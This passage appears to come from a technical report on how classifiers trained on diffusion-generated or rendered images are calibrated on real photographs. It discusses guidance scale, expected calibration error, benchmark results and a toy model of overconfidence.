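# Calibration and out-of-distribution behavior of perception models trained on generated images

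## How generated images are used for training and how confidence is measured

Perception models are neural networks that identify what an image contains. An image classifier assigns one label to the whole image, an object detector draws labelled boxes around objects, and a segmentation model labels every pixel. For most of the field's history, these models learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand. Hand labelling is slow and expensive, and some scenes, such as a child behind a parked van or a truck on its side, are too rare to photograph in large numbers. Researchers and companies therefore increasingly train models on computer-generated images, then run them on real camera images.

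With each label, the model outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the label is to be right, and other software acts on that number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when the camera network cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle is there. This safeguard fails if the confidence stays high when the label is wrong. How far the confidence can be trusted after training on generated images depends first on where the images and their labels come from.

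### From a class name to a training set

The simplest method needs only a list of class names. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) took the class names, but not the photographs, from ImageNet, a benchmark of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used each name as a prompt for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated as many images per class as ImageNet has, and labeled each image with its class name. They then trained a ResNet-50, a common fifty-layer classifier, from scratch on these images and tested it on real ImageNet photographs. Most of their experiments used a subset of 100 classes. On that subset, their best model classified 73.3% of the real photographs correctly after training on fifty times as many generated images as the real set has. The same network trained on the real set scored 87.4%. They measured accuracy but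 not calibration.

A synthetic-trained model, like this ResNet-50, is trained only on generated or rendered images. A partly synthetic model is also trained on real images, and its synthetic fraction is the share of its training images that are synthetic, from 0 to 1.

In an ordinary dataset, an annotator looks at each photograph and labels what is in it, sometimes wrongly. A generated image takes its label from the prompt, and no one checks that the image matches it. For example, the ImageNet class "papillon" is a breed of toy spaniel, but Stable Diffusion drew butterflies when the prompt contained only that word (*papillon* is French for butterfly). Those images entered the training set labeled as dogs. Adding the dictionary definition of the class to the prompt produced dogs instead. When Sariyildiz and colleagues prompted for objects in varied settings, some images lacked the object but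 kept its label.

Some models use the prompt without turning it into a class label. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) tests two such designs alongside the supervised recipe above. In the self-supervised design, a language model writes a prompt around some concept, the generator draws several images from it, and the network learns to give images from the same prompt similar internal representations. In the image-text design, which follows OpenAI's CLIP, the network learns to match each image with its own caption, and it classifies a photograph by finding the class name that fits best. A self-supervised network has no class scores of its own, so Singh and colleagues fitted a final classification layer on real ImageNet photographs. Its confidence therefore comes from a layer trained on real images, while the rest of the network was trained on 600 million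 synthetic images, so the finished classifier is partly synthetic by the definitions above.

### Simulators, text-to-image models and driving world models

Text-to-image generation is the newest way to mass-produce images for training classifiers, but simulators and game engines were used for years before it. A renderer draws each image from a three-dimensional scene, so the program already has the data on every object's identity and position and can label each pixel. The labels match the image because both come from the same scene. Sariyildiz and colleagues list human pose, segmentation and the estimation of motion between video frames among the tasks for which such data had become standard. Rendered images differ from camera images in texture, lighting and clutter, and the scenes are laborious to build.

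Text-to-image diffusion models make the opposite tradeoff. Their images resemble the web photographs they were trained on, and adding a class takes only one line of text, but the images match their labels less reliably, as the butterfly example shows.

Driving researchers have recently added a third source, the generative world model, which produces video of how a street scene unfolds under conditions the user sets. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) fine-tunes a general video generator on driving recordings, the larger set of which contains about 20,000 hours of six-camera footage from an NVIDIA platform. One network turns a high-definition road map and a text prompt into single-camera video, and another extends that video to the remaining cameras. *HelloWorld* (2026), which has two billion parameters, generates seven synchronized camera views from the car's position and heading, the road map,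 and 3D boxes that mark where other road users should appear.

Those boxes can double as training labels for a detector. They are far more exact than a class name in a text prompt, but less reliable than a simulator's labels because the network may not put a convincing cyclist inside every box. The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) credits such systems with extending training data to rare and safety-critical scenes. Those are the scenes where a driving model most needs trustworthy confidence.

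It is not settled how much generated video helps. Detectors that use it are usually trained first on generated video and then on real recordings. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that this schedule gives the detector twice as many passes over data as the real-only baseline. When the baseline had the same number of passes, the advantage of the earlier methods became negligible. The paper's own method, which inserts edited objects into real scenes, improved detection and tracking with a synthetic share below 2%. That result concerns detection quality and leaves open whether the detectors' confidence became more or less reliable.

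### The guidance scale

Diffusion models have one setting that matters for everything downstream. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step a network looks at the current noisy image $x$ and estimates the noise in it, which it then partly subtracts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to make this estimate in two ways, with the class or prompt $c$ and without it, simply by dropping $c$ at random from some of the training examples. At generation time they combine the two estimates:

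$$\tilde{\epsilon}(x, c) = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x, c) - w\,\epsilon(x)$$

Here $\epsilon(x,c)$ is the estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon(x)$ is the estimate without it, and $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w = 0$, the estimate with the prompt is used unchanged. Larger values push each step further in the direction that the prompt shifts the estimate.

Much software uses another form of the same formula, which *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) writes as $\epsilon(x) + s\,(\epsilon(x,c) - \epsilon(x))$. Multiplying out gives $s = 1 + w$, so a scale $s$ above 1 is equivalent to a strength $w$ above 0, as *Can Diffusion Model Conditionally Generate Astrophysical Images?* (2023) also notes. Stable Diffusion uses $s$, so its default guidance scale of 7.5 means $w = 6.5$, and a scale of 1 means no guidance.

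Raising the scale makes each image match its prompt more closely and makes the images more alike. The reason shows in the distribution from which guided sampling approximately draws. If $p(x \mid c)$ is the model's distribution of images for class $c$, guidance multiplies it by $p(c \mid x)^w$, the probability that the image belongs to class $c$, raised to the power $w$. Take one image that belongs to its class with probability 0.9 and another that could equally well be something else, at 0.5. At $w = 1$ the extra factor favours the clear image by 1.8 to 1. At $w = 6.5$ it favours the clear image by about 46 to 1, and ambiguous pictures all but vanish from the output. (Real networks follow this only roughly. Ho and Salimans stress that the combined estimate does not in general correspond to any actual classifier.)

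They illustrate the effect with three classes, each a round cloud of points in a plane. As guidance increases, each cloud moves away from the other two and shrinks. In a similar toy experiment, *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) found that guidance removed outliers and concentrated the remaining samples at the centre of the distribution.

High guidance scales work well for illustration, where values between 6 and 9 are usual, but poorly for generating training images. Sariyildiz and colleagues lowered the scale from 7.5 to 2.0 with the prompts unchanged, and accuracy on real photographs rose from 43.1% to 63.5% on the 100-class subset and from 26.2% to 42.9% on the full 1,000 classes. The images at 2.0 looked slightly worse, and some were plainly unrealistic. Both comparisons measure accuracy, but guidance also affects confidence. High guidance produces few ambiguous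 images, and a classifier trained on few such images gets little practice in giving intermediate probabilities.

### Confidence and calibration

In its last layer a classifier computes one raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling all the scores raises the highest probability to 0.98 but leaves the prediction, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. Temperature scaling, the simplest correction for poorly calibrated confidence, uses this property by dividing all scores by one fitted number.

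Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, a calibrated model gets 80 right, and the same must hold at every other level:

$$P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

A model is overconfident where its accuracy falls short of its confidence, and underconfident where accuracy is the higher of the two.

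Ordinary training pushes models towards overconfidence. The usual loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the labelled class. Guo and colleagues describe how, once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident in predictions that are already right. Standard labels add to the problem because they give all the probability to one class. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) objects that a clear picture of a cat and an ambiguous cat-dog hybrid therefore get equally certain labels. The paper instead uses a diffusion model to generate images that blend two classes and gives each a graded label. Generated images can thus have labels that express uncertainty, although the usual pipeline labels each image with full certainty.

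*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) notes that, with unlimited data, the usual training losses reach their minimum at a perfectly calibrated model. This guarantee applies only to data like the training data. A model trained on generated images that reached this minimum would be calibrated on new images from the same generator, but not necessarily on photographs.

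A model can be accurate but badly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network, LeNet, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model can also be nearly useless. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts class 1 with confidence 0.6. If 60% of the examples belong to class 1, its confidence matches its accuracy.

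Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, and for some years people expected newer networks to continue this trend. But Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models and found that the newest designs, especially those without convolutions, were both accurate and well calibrated. Calibration differed greatly between architectures but barely changed with the amount of pretraining data. For one ResNet design, the calibration error after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 as the number of pretraining images increased 300-fold. Comparisons between models trained on synthetic and real images therefore have to hold the architecture fixed, or they will mostly measure the effect of architecture.

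### Expected calibration error

The standard summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images, 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and 40 at 0.65.

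| Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. On average, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by eleven percentage points, and most of the error comes from the images on which it was most confident.

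ECE ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the accuracy in the lower row were 0.70 instead of 0.60, the model would be underconfident there, but the ECE would still be 0.11. Lane lists a signed version that keeps the direction of each gap. In the changed example, this version gives 0.07 on the overconfident side, because the two errors partly cancel. If a paper reports only ECE, readers can't tell whether a model tends to be overconfident or underconfident, and those are very different faults in a car.

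Errors can also cancel inside a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin in which half the predictions have a score of 0.35, the other half 0.65, and the true rate for all of them is 0.5. The scores average 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every score is off by 0.15. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) warns that an apparent improvement from one method to the next may be due to this cancellation. Using more bins reduces the problem but leaves fewer images in each bin, which makes the accuracies noisier. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), modern models produce such high confidences that the last few bins tend to hold most of the images and therefore most of the weight.

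Sampling noise inflates ECE, because ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real ResNet, and computed its ECE on samples of 200 images with the customary 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias can also change which recalibration method looks best. For ten real classifiers, the usual ECE selected the same method as the study's best reference estimate in three cases, and a less biased variant did so in seven. Small differences in ECE therefore deserve suspicion when the test set is small, as is common where real images are scarce and people turn to generated ones. The bias also makes ECE values from different papers hard to compare, because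 binning varies. Singh and colleagues use 20 bins, and Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins with equal numbers of images.

ECE also covers only the top prediction. If a network assigns 0.50 to "car" and 0.45 to "pedestrian", ECE does not include the 0.45, even though it matters a great deal to a braking system.

ECE depends on the test set as well as the model. Minderer and colleagues tested the same networks on clean ImageNet photographs and on versions degraded by effects such as blur and pixelation, and calibration error generally grew with the severity of the damage. The choice of test set can also greatly affect the results for a model trained on generated images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on images from thirteen generators and tested each classifier on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. The classifier trained on Stable Diffusion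 1.5 images scored 79.6% on generated images and 45.5% on real ones. The one trained on images from Qwen, a much newer generator, scored 97.9% and 9.9%. A test on generated images also repeats any labelling mistake in the training set, so a classifier that had learned to label butterflies as papillons, a dog breed, would pass it.

A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. The Qwen-trained classifier would therefore be calibrated on both test sets only if its average confidence were 88 percentage points lower on real images than on generated ones. The table does not include confidence, so the actual drop cannot be determined from it, and a low ECE on generated images would not reveal it either.

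Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are often reported alongside ECE. Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the true class, so it rises sharply when the model makes confident mistakes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Neither requires bins, but both depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve on either just by getting more images right.

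### A strange truck and a cow

Two kinds of difficult input need separate treatment. The first is distribution shift, in which test images differ from training images but the classes stay the same. For example, a car's camera network might be trained on generated street scenes with four classes (car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian), then encounter a truck lying on its side across a foggy lane, unlike anything in its training images. The correct label is still one of the four classes, so the network can be right or wrong and calibration still makes sense. If it classifies six in ten such trucks correctly, its confidence on them should be about 0.6.

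Suppose a model with four classes, none of which is "cow", sees a cow in the road. Every answer it can give is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence would be zero. Softmax cannot output that, because the four probabilities must add up to 1 and the highest is therefore at least 0.25. The cow is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, an image of a class the model was never taught, and the model should flag it. Singh and colleagues use the common rule, which accepts an image if the confidence reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise.

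That rule uses the same confidence score that is supposed to be calibrated on the truck. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags the overturned truck, which has a properly calibrated confidence of 0.6, but not a cow that the network labels "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.85. Good calibration on unusual trucks is therefore no evidence that the network will flag cows, so the two abilities need separate tests.

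The literature often uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) both for distribution shift and for inputs outside the model's classes. Singh and colleagues report "OOD calibration" on ImageNet-R, which holds drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes, and on ImageNet-A, which holds photographs of ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 tends to get wrong. This report classes both datasets as distribution shift. In the same paper, "OOD detection" means telling ImageNet photographs apart from images of scenes and species in other collections, which fall outside the model's classes.

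A model trained only on generated images faces distribution shift even on ordinary photographs. A photograph of an upright truck in clear weather already differs from every image in its training set, and an overturned truck in fog adds a second shift.

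## Measured calibration of classifiers trained on generated images

Many papers have measured the accuracy of synthetic-trained models on real photographs, but few have measured whether the models' confidence matches that accuracy. The broadest calibration study is a 2024 benchmark by Singh and colleagues, which compares four models trained on synthetic images with nine trained on real ones. They conclude that the synthetic-trained models are mostly well calibrated on ImageNet photographs. However, the most accurate of the four had a final layer trained on real photographs, and the two of the four that were ordinary classifiers were clearly worse calibrated than their real-trained counterparts.

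### The models in the benchmark

SynResNet50 is the ResNet-50 that Sariyildiz and colleagues trained to predict class labels from Stable Diffusion images. Each prompt combined a class name, the class's broader category and one of 365 kinds of place. SynViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It also learned to predict class labels, but its images came from prompts that contained only the class name. SynCLR uses the self-supervised design described earlier, and SynCLIP uses the image-text design.

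Five of the nine baselines are supervised classifiers trained on real ImageNet photographs (ResNet50, ViT-B, DeiT-III, Swin and ConvNeXt). Three are self-supervised (DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3), and the last is CLIP. The table pairs each synthetic model with its closest real-trained counterpart.

| Model | Images it learned from | Source of its class scores | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
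| SynResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | Same training | 42.9% |
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million real | Same training | 80.1% |
| SynViT-B | 16 million generated | Same training | 51.0% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | Same training | 76.8% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | Layer fitted on real ImageNet | 80.5% |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | Layer fitted on real ImageNet | 76.7% |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | Match between image and class name | 55.1% |
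| CLIP | 400 million real | Match between image and class name | 68.3% |

The paper gives two sizes for SynViT-B's training set, about 1 million images in one passage and 16 million in a table. The model in the main comparison must have been trained on 16 million, since the paper's separate test of data size reports 51% accuracy at 16 million images and 44% at 1 million.

Each synthetic model shares an architecture with its baseline, but not always a training recipe. Singh and colleagues took their supervised baselines from a public model library, whose ResNet-50 scores 80.1%. The ResNet-50 trained on real ImageNet images in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* scores 73.0%. The recipe can evidently change accuracy by several points, and it can change confidence too, so some of the gap between a synthetic model and its baseline may come from the recipe rather than the images.

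### Results on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

Singh and colleagues computed ECE with 20 bins on three sets of real images and plotted it against each model's test error. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the models trained on synthetic images were mostly well calibrated. The self-supervised and image-text models were about as well calibrated as their counterparts trained on real images, but SynResNet50 and SynViT-B were worse calibrated than theirs. The good calibration partly carried over to the drawings and sculptures in ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 tends to get wrong, all the models were rather poorly calibrated, though those trained on real images were generally better.

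The paper suggests that results may differ between the test sets because of Stable Diffusion's training data. The model was trained on images scraped from the web, which include many ordinary photographs, cartoons and sketches, so its output may already cover much of ImageNet and ImageNet-R. The odd photographs in ImageNet-A are hard to find online. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for the difference between the models, because SynViT-B and SynCLIP were both trained on text-to-image output and had ECEs of 0.28 and 0.16 respectively in the paper's tests of data size.

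Singh and colleagues call the ImageNet test "in-distribution". The term fits the supervised baselines but not SynResNet50, SynViT-B and SynCLIP, which were not trained on any ImageNet photographs.

### SynCLR's final layer

SynCLR is only partly a classifier trained on generated images. Its earlier layers learned from 600 million generated images, but its final layer learned from labeled ImageNet photographs. Singh and colleagues trained that layer for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and tried ten learning rates to find the best version.

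That layer sets the model's confidence, and it was trained on photographs like those in the test. Ordinary training favors calibration on data like the training data, so one would expect a low ECE on ImageNet if the underlying features are reasonably good.

MAE, MoCo v3 and DINOv2 received the same kind of final layer as SynCLR, so the comparison shows that a layer trained on top of features learned from generated images can be about as well calibrated as one trained on top of features learned from photographs. This is still useful to a developer who has labeled real images, but not to one who would have to train the final layer on generated images too. By image count, SynCLR is more than 99% synthetic, but that figure means little without knowing which layers were trained on the real images.

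### Prompts, data size and accuracy

The clearest numbers for a fully synthetic classifier come from a further test of SynViT-B. Singh and colleagues compared versions trained on 1, 4, 8 and 16 million images, using three kinds of prompt to generate the images. The first is the class name alone. The second puts the class name into one of 80 stock phrases written for CLIP, such as "high-quality photo of" the class. The third adds a caption from BLIP2, an image-captioning model. For the class "tench", a freshwater fish, the caption might mention a man holding a fish.

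| Prompt | Measure | 1M | 4M | 8M | 16M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | Accuracy | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| | ECE | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| | Sum | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CLIP phrases | Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| | ECE | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| | Sum | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| | ECE | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
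| | Sum | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

More images and richer prompts both lowered the ECE. Singh and colleagues say the richer prompts produced more varied images. Most of the gain from the CLIP phrases and the captions came between 1 and 4 million images, and quadrupling the set again lowered ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The sums, which are not in the paper, help to show why ECE fell. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE:

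$$|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}| \le \text{ECE}$$

A model's average confidence differs from its accuracy by at most its ECE, because ECE averages the absolute gaps across bins, whereas gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall difference. Accuracy plus ECE is therefore the highest average confidence the model can have had, and it equals the average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin.

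The sum of accuracy and ECE stays between 0.75 and 0.80 in all twelve models, while accuracy ranges from 0.44 to 0.60 and ECE from 0.33 to 0.16. If the models were overconfident throughout, as seems likely, this sum equals their average confidence, so all twelve were about equally confident. On that reading, rising accuracy explains nearly all of the fall in ECE, and the models did not become less confident on the photographs they got wrong.

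Prompts had a modest effect of their own. The model trained on 8 million images generated from class names reached 0.50 accuracy and an ECE of 0.29, while the one trained on only 1 million images generated from captions reached the same accuracy and an ECE of 0.25. Captioning models describe existing pictures, so the captions may have passed on some of the variety of real scenes. Even in the best of the twelve models, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, a large error for software that acts on the confidence.

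SynCLIP is better evidence for synthetic training. As its training set grew from 64 million to 371 million images, its ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.16, while the ECE of the same model trained on real images fell from 0.22 to 0.14 (a mixture did better than either). With the largest training sets, the synthetic version was far less accurate than the real one (0.55 against 0.66) but only slightly worse calibrated. Accuracy plus ECE is 0.71 for the synthetic version and 0.80 for the real one, which suggests that the synthetic version's confidence was also lower, roughly in line with its accuracy. No part of SynCLIP was trained on real photographs, so the SynCLR caveat doesn't apply. However, an ECE of 0.14 is itself high, so a model can match real-trained CLIP and still be poorly calibrated.

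### The direction of the error

The argument from the sums assumes that the synthetic models were overconfident. ECE alone can't confirm this because it doesn't show the direction of the error, and Singh and colleagues published no reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence and would show it. There are still reasons to expect overconfidence. *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) reports that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones, and a model trained on easy images is rarely penalized for high confidence. Underconfidence would also be strange, since the class-name model with 1 million images would need an average confidence as low as 0.11 while being right 44% of the time.

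The direction of miscalibration is less predictable for the real-trained baselines. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured the calibration of six families of real-trained models on ImageNet. Older designs were overconfident, as Guo and colleagues had found earlier, but the newest ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, also a baseline in the 2024 benchmark, classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly with an ECE of 0.094. An older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038.

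ConvNeXt has the higher ECE of the two because it is underconfident. An overconfident model trained on synthetic images with the same ECE would appear at the same height on the benchmark's plot, so it could look "comparable" to ConvNeXt even though it would be a worse basis for decisions.

The same finding suggests another explanation for the ImageNet-A result. Singh and colleagues suppose that the real-trained models were better calibrated there because noise in real datasets prepares a model for difficult photographs. Hekler and colleagues found that distribution shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy. A model that starts out underconfident can therefore move closer to calibration as the images get harder, and ConvNeXt's ECE improved slightly on ImageNet-A. Some of the real-trained models' advantage may come from this effect. Separating the two explanations would require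 published signed errors for all thirteen models.

In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, to make chest X-rays, kidney CT scans and photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned classifiers on 220 generated images per task, tested them on real patients' images, and plotted predicted risk against the share of patients who had the disease. The models trained on generated images came closer to the ideal line than those trained on real images for kidney stones and for pneumonia in one X-ray collection. They did not come closer in the other comparisons, and they generally overestimated risk.

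Overestimating risk is related to overconfidence, but a model that overestimates risk can also be underconfident. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of disease when 10% have it. It predicts "healthy" for each of them with confidence 0.7 and is right 90% of the time, so by the usual definition it is underconfident. If it gave them a 90% risk when 70% were ill, it would be overconfident.

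The share of images showing disease also affects calibration. Half the generated images in each task showed disease, compared with 125 of 1,149 images (about 11%) in the public retina collection. A model trained with disease in half its images will overestimate risk in such a collection, whether those images were real or generated. If nothing else differed between training and test images, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to a true risk of about 11%.

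The X-ray experiment isolates the effect of the training images better than the retina experiment, because Peng and colleagues trained the comparison model on an equally large, equally balanced set of real X-rays, using the same architecture and settings. On the larger of their two X-ray collections, with 14,863 images, the model trained on real images was generally better calibrated. In the retina experiment, the comparison model was a large one pretrained on eye images, so the results mix the effect of the images with that of the model.

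The study also shows why scores like AUROC can't replace measures of calibration. On the 14,863 X-rays, the two kinds of training gave AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.908, a difference that was not statistically significant. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though the model would now underestimate risk by half.

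### The few measurements since 2024

Few measurements from 2025 and 2026 exist, and those that directly concern generated training images are medical. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of expected calibration error (ECE) figures in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on CheXpert, a collection of real chest X-rays, and generated about 84,000 images. They then compared seven classifiers, each trained on real or on synthetic X-rays, on three real collections.

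The synthetic-trained version had the lower ECE in 20 of the 21 comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.015. In the exception, a ResNet-50 model had an ECE of 0.033 after synthetic training and 0.029 after real training. The synthetic-trained versions also separated sick from healthy patients better in all 21. That is surprising because the test images came from the same three collections as the real training images. Rehman and colleagues credit the synthetic set's even balance of diseases and varied images.

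It is doubtful how far this carries over to other models trained on generated images, because the generator had learned from real X-rays and the paper's two main classifiers started from CXR-CLIP, a network already trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. The classifiers' lower layers were therefore trained on real images first, and their final layer could learn from generated images alone, whereas in SynCLR the lower layers were trained only on generated images and the final layer on real ones. The ECE values, mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, also can't be compared with SynViT-B's, because an X-ray model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each disease, most of them an easy "no", while SynViT-B must choose among 1,000 classes.

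In *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) trained seven networks on real X-rays, then retrained only the final layer of each on real X-rays that an image editor had altered to add or remove findings such as a lung mass. They report better calibration than with images from their earlier method, which did not preserve the patient's anatomy. This result concerns fine-tuning models already trained on real images, and is only weak evidence about replacing real images with generated ones.

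Liu (2026) writes in *SCALE* that researchers usually judge large pathology models by AUC and accuracy, without testing calibration. He also found a pattern in the calibration of eight such models that was not apparent from the overall ECE. His remedy uses synthetic points interpolated between the internal representations of real images, so the paper doesn't measure how training on generated images affects calibration.

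Studies of other organs follow the habit that Liu describes. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* replaced real microscope images with synthetic ones in steps of 10% until no real images remained, and found that accuracy and AUROC stayed stable. *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer’s Disease* reported an AUC of 0.779 for synthetic training and 0.869 for real training, tested on 44 real participants. Such a small test set could hardly have supported a calibration estimate, since ECE is already biased upwards at 200 images.

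The 2024 benchmark remains the main evidence for ordinary photographs, but its generators are now old, and newer ones may well give different results. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, none of the twelve other generators matched Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a source of training images. A ResNet-50 trained on images from the newer Flux-dev classified 19.3% of real photographs correctly. By the inequality above, if its average confidence on those photographs were 0.5, its ECE would be at least 0.307.

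## Overconfidence from training images that are too typical

The figures in the 2024 benchmark suggest that classifiers trained on generated images are overconfident on photographs, but they don't show why. One explanation is that the generated images are too typical. A text-to-image model prompted for a truck usually produces a clean, unambiguous example. A classifier trained on thousands of such trucks sees almost no images that might show either a truck or a bus, so training rarely pushes it to output a probability like 0.6.

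The argument has five steps:

1. A generator that receives only a class name produces prototypical images, close to the most typical appearance of the class.
2. Guidance strengthens this tendency and removes images that could belong to two classes.
3. Every image enters the training set with all the probability on one class.
4. A classifier fitted to such well-separated classes learns a confidence that climbs steeply on either side of the boundary between them.
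5. Real photographs include ambiguous cases. They fall near the boundary, where the classifier had few training images, and it gives them high confidence anyway.

Some of these steps have been proved in simplified settings, and others are supported by experiments. None of the works discussed here studies the whole chain from a generator's settings to a classifier's confidence on real photographs.

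### Two bell curves

Suppose that an image is a single number $x$ and that two classes, A and B, are equally common. Real images of A follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Real images of B have mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The curves overlap, and the probability that an image at $x$ belongs to A is

$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

The quantity $2x$ is the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. For classes with means $\pm m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the logit is $2mx/\sigma^2$. At $x = 0.5$ the real logit is 1 and the probability of A is 0.73, so a calibrated classifier would label such an image A with that confidence.

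If a generator gets both means right but varies its images too little, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier becomes overconfident. The logit is inversely proportional to the variance, so it becomes $8x$, four times its correct value for real images. At $x = 0.5$, the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.98, which is correct for the generated images. On real images at the same point, a classifier that had learned this probability would be wrong 27% of the time, rather than the 2% its confidence implies.

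| Classifier trained on the narrow classes | Tested on generated images | Tested on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Average confidence | 97.7% | 95.8% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.117 |

The best possible boundary for the real images is $x = 0$, which gives 84.1% accuracy. Training on the generated images gives the same boundary, so the narrowing makes the classifier overconfident on real images without reducing its accuracy.

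A classifier can become overconfident even when its training set includes images from the ambiguous region. About 18% of the generated images and about 27% of the real images lie within 0.55 of the boundary, where a real image has at most a 75% chance of belonging to the likelier class. The generated images in this region belong to the likelier class too consistently.

Labels of full certainty aren't harmful by themselves either. If a training set contains 100 real images at $x = 0.5$, 73 labeled A and 27 labeled B, the training loss is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.73 there, so the labels average out to the right probability. They cause harm when the images have the wrong mix of labels, as the generated ones do, or when a large network memorizes individual images, which is the cause of overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described for real data.

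A generator that draws narrow classes can also leave out a whole kind of image, and the two problems together produce very confident mistakes on edge cases. Suppose one in ten real images of A comes from a second bell curve centered at −1.5, like overturned trucks in a class of mostly upright ones, and the generator never draws any. At $x = -1.5$, the correct probability of B is 0.86, but the classifier trained on the narrow classes has a logit of −12 and gives B a probability of 0.99999. It gets about one in seven images at this point wrong, while its confidence implies an error rate of about one in 160,000.

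### What guidance does to the samples

Under ideal guidance, the factor of four would correspond to a guidance scale of four. Since guidance approximately multiplies the density of each class by $p(c \mid x)^w$, a classifier trained on guided images of two equally common classes learns the logit

$$\log\frac{\tilde p(A\mid x)}{\tilde p(B\mid x)} = (1+w)\,\log\frac{p(A\mid x)}{p(B\mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

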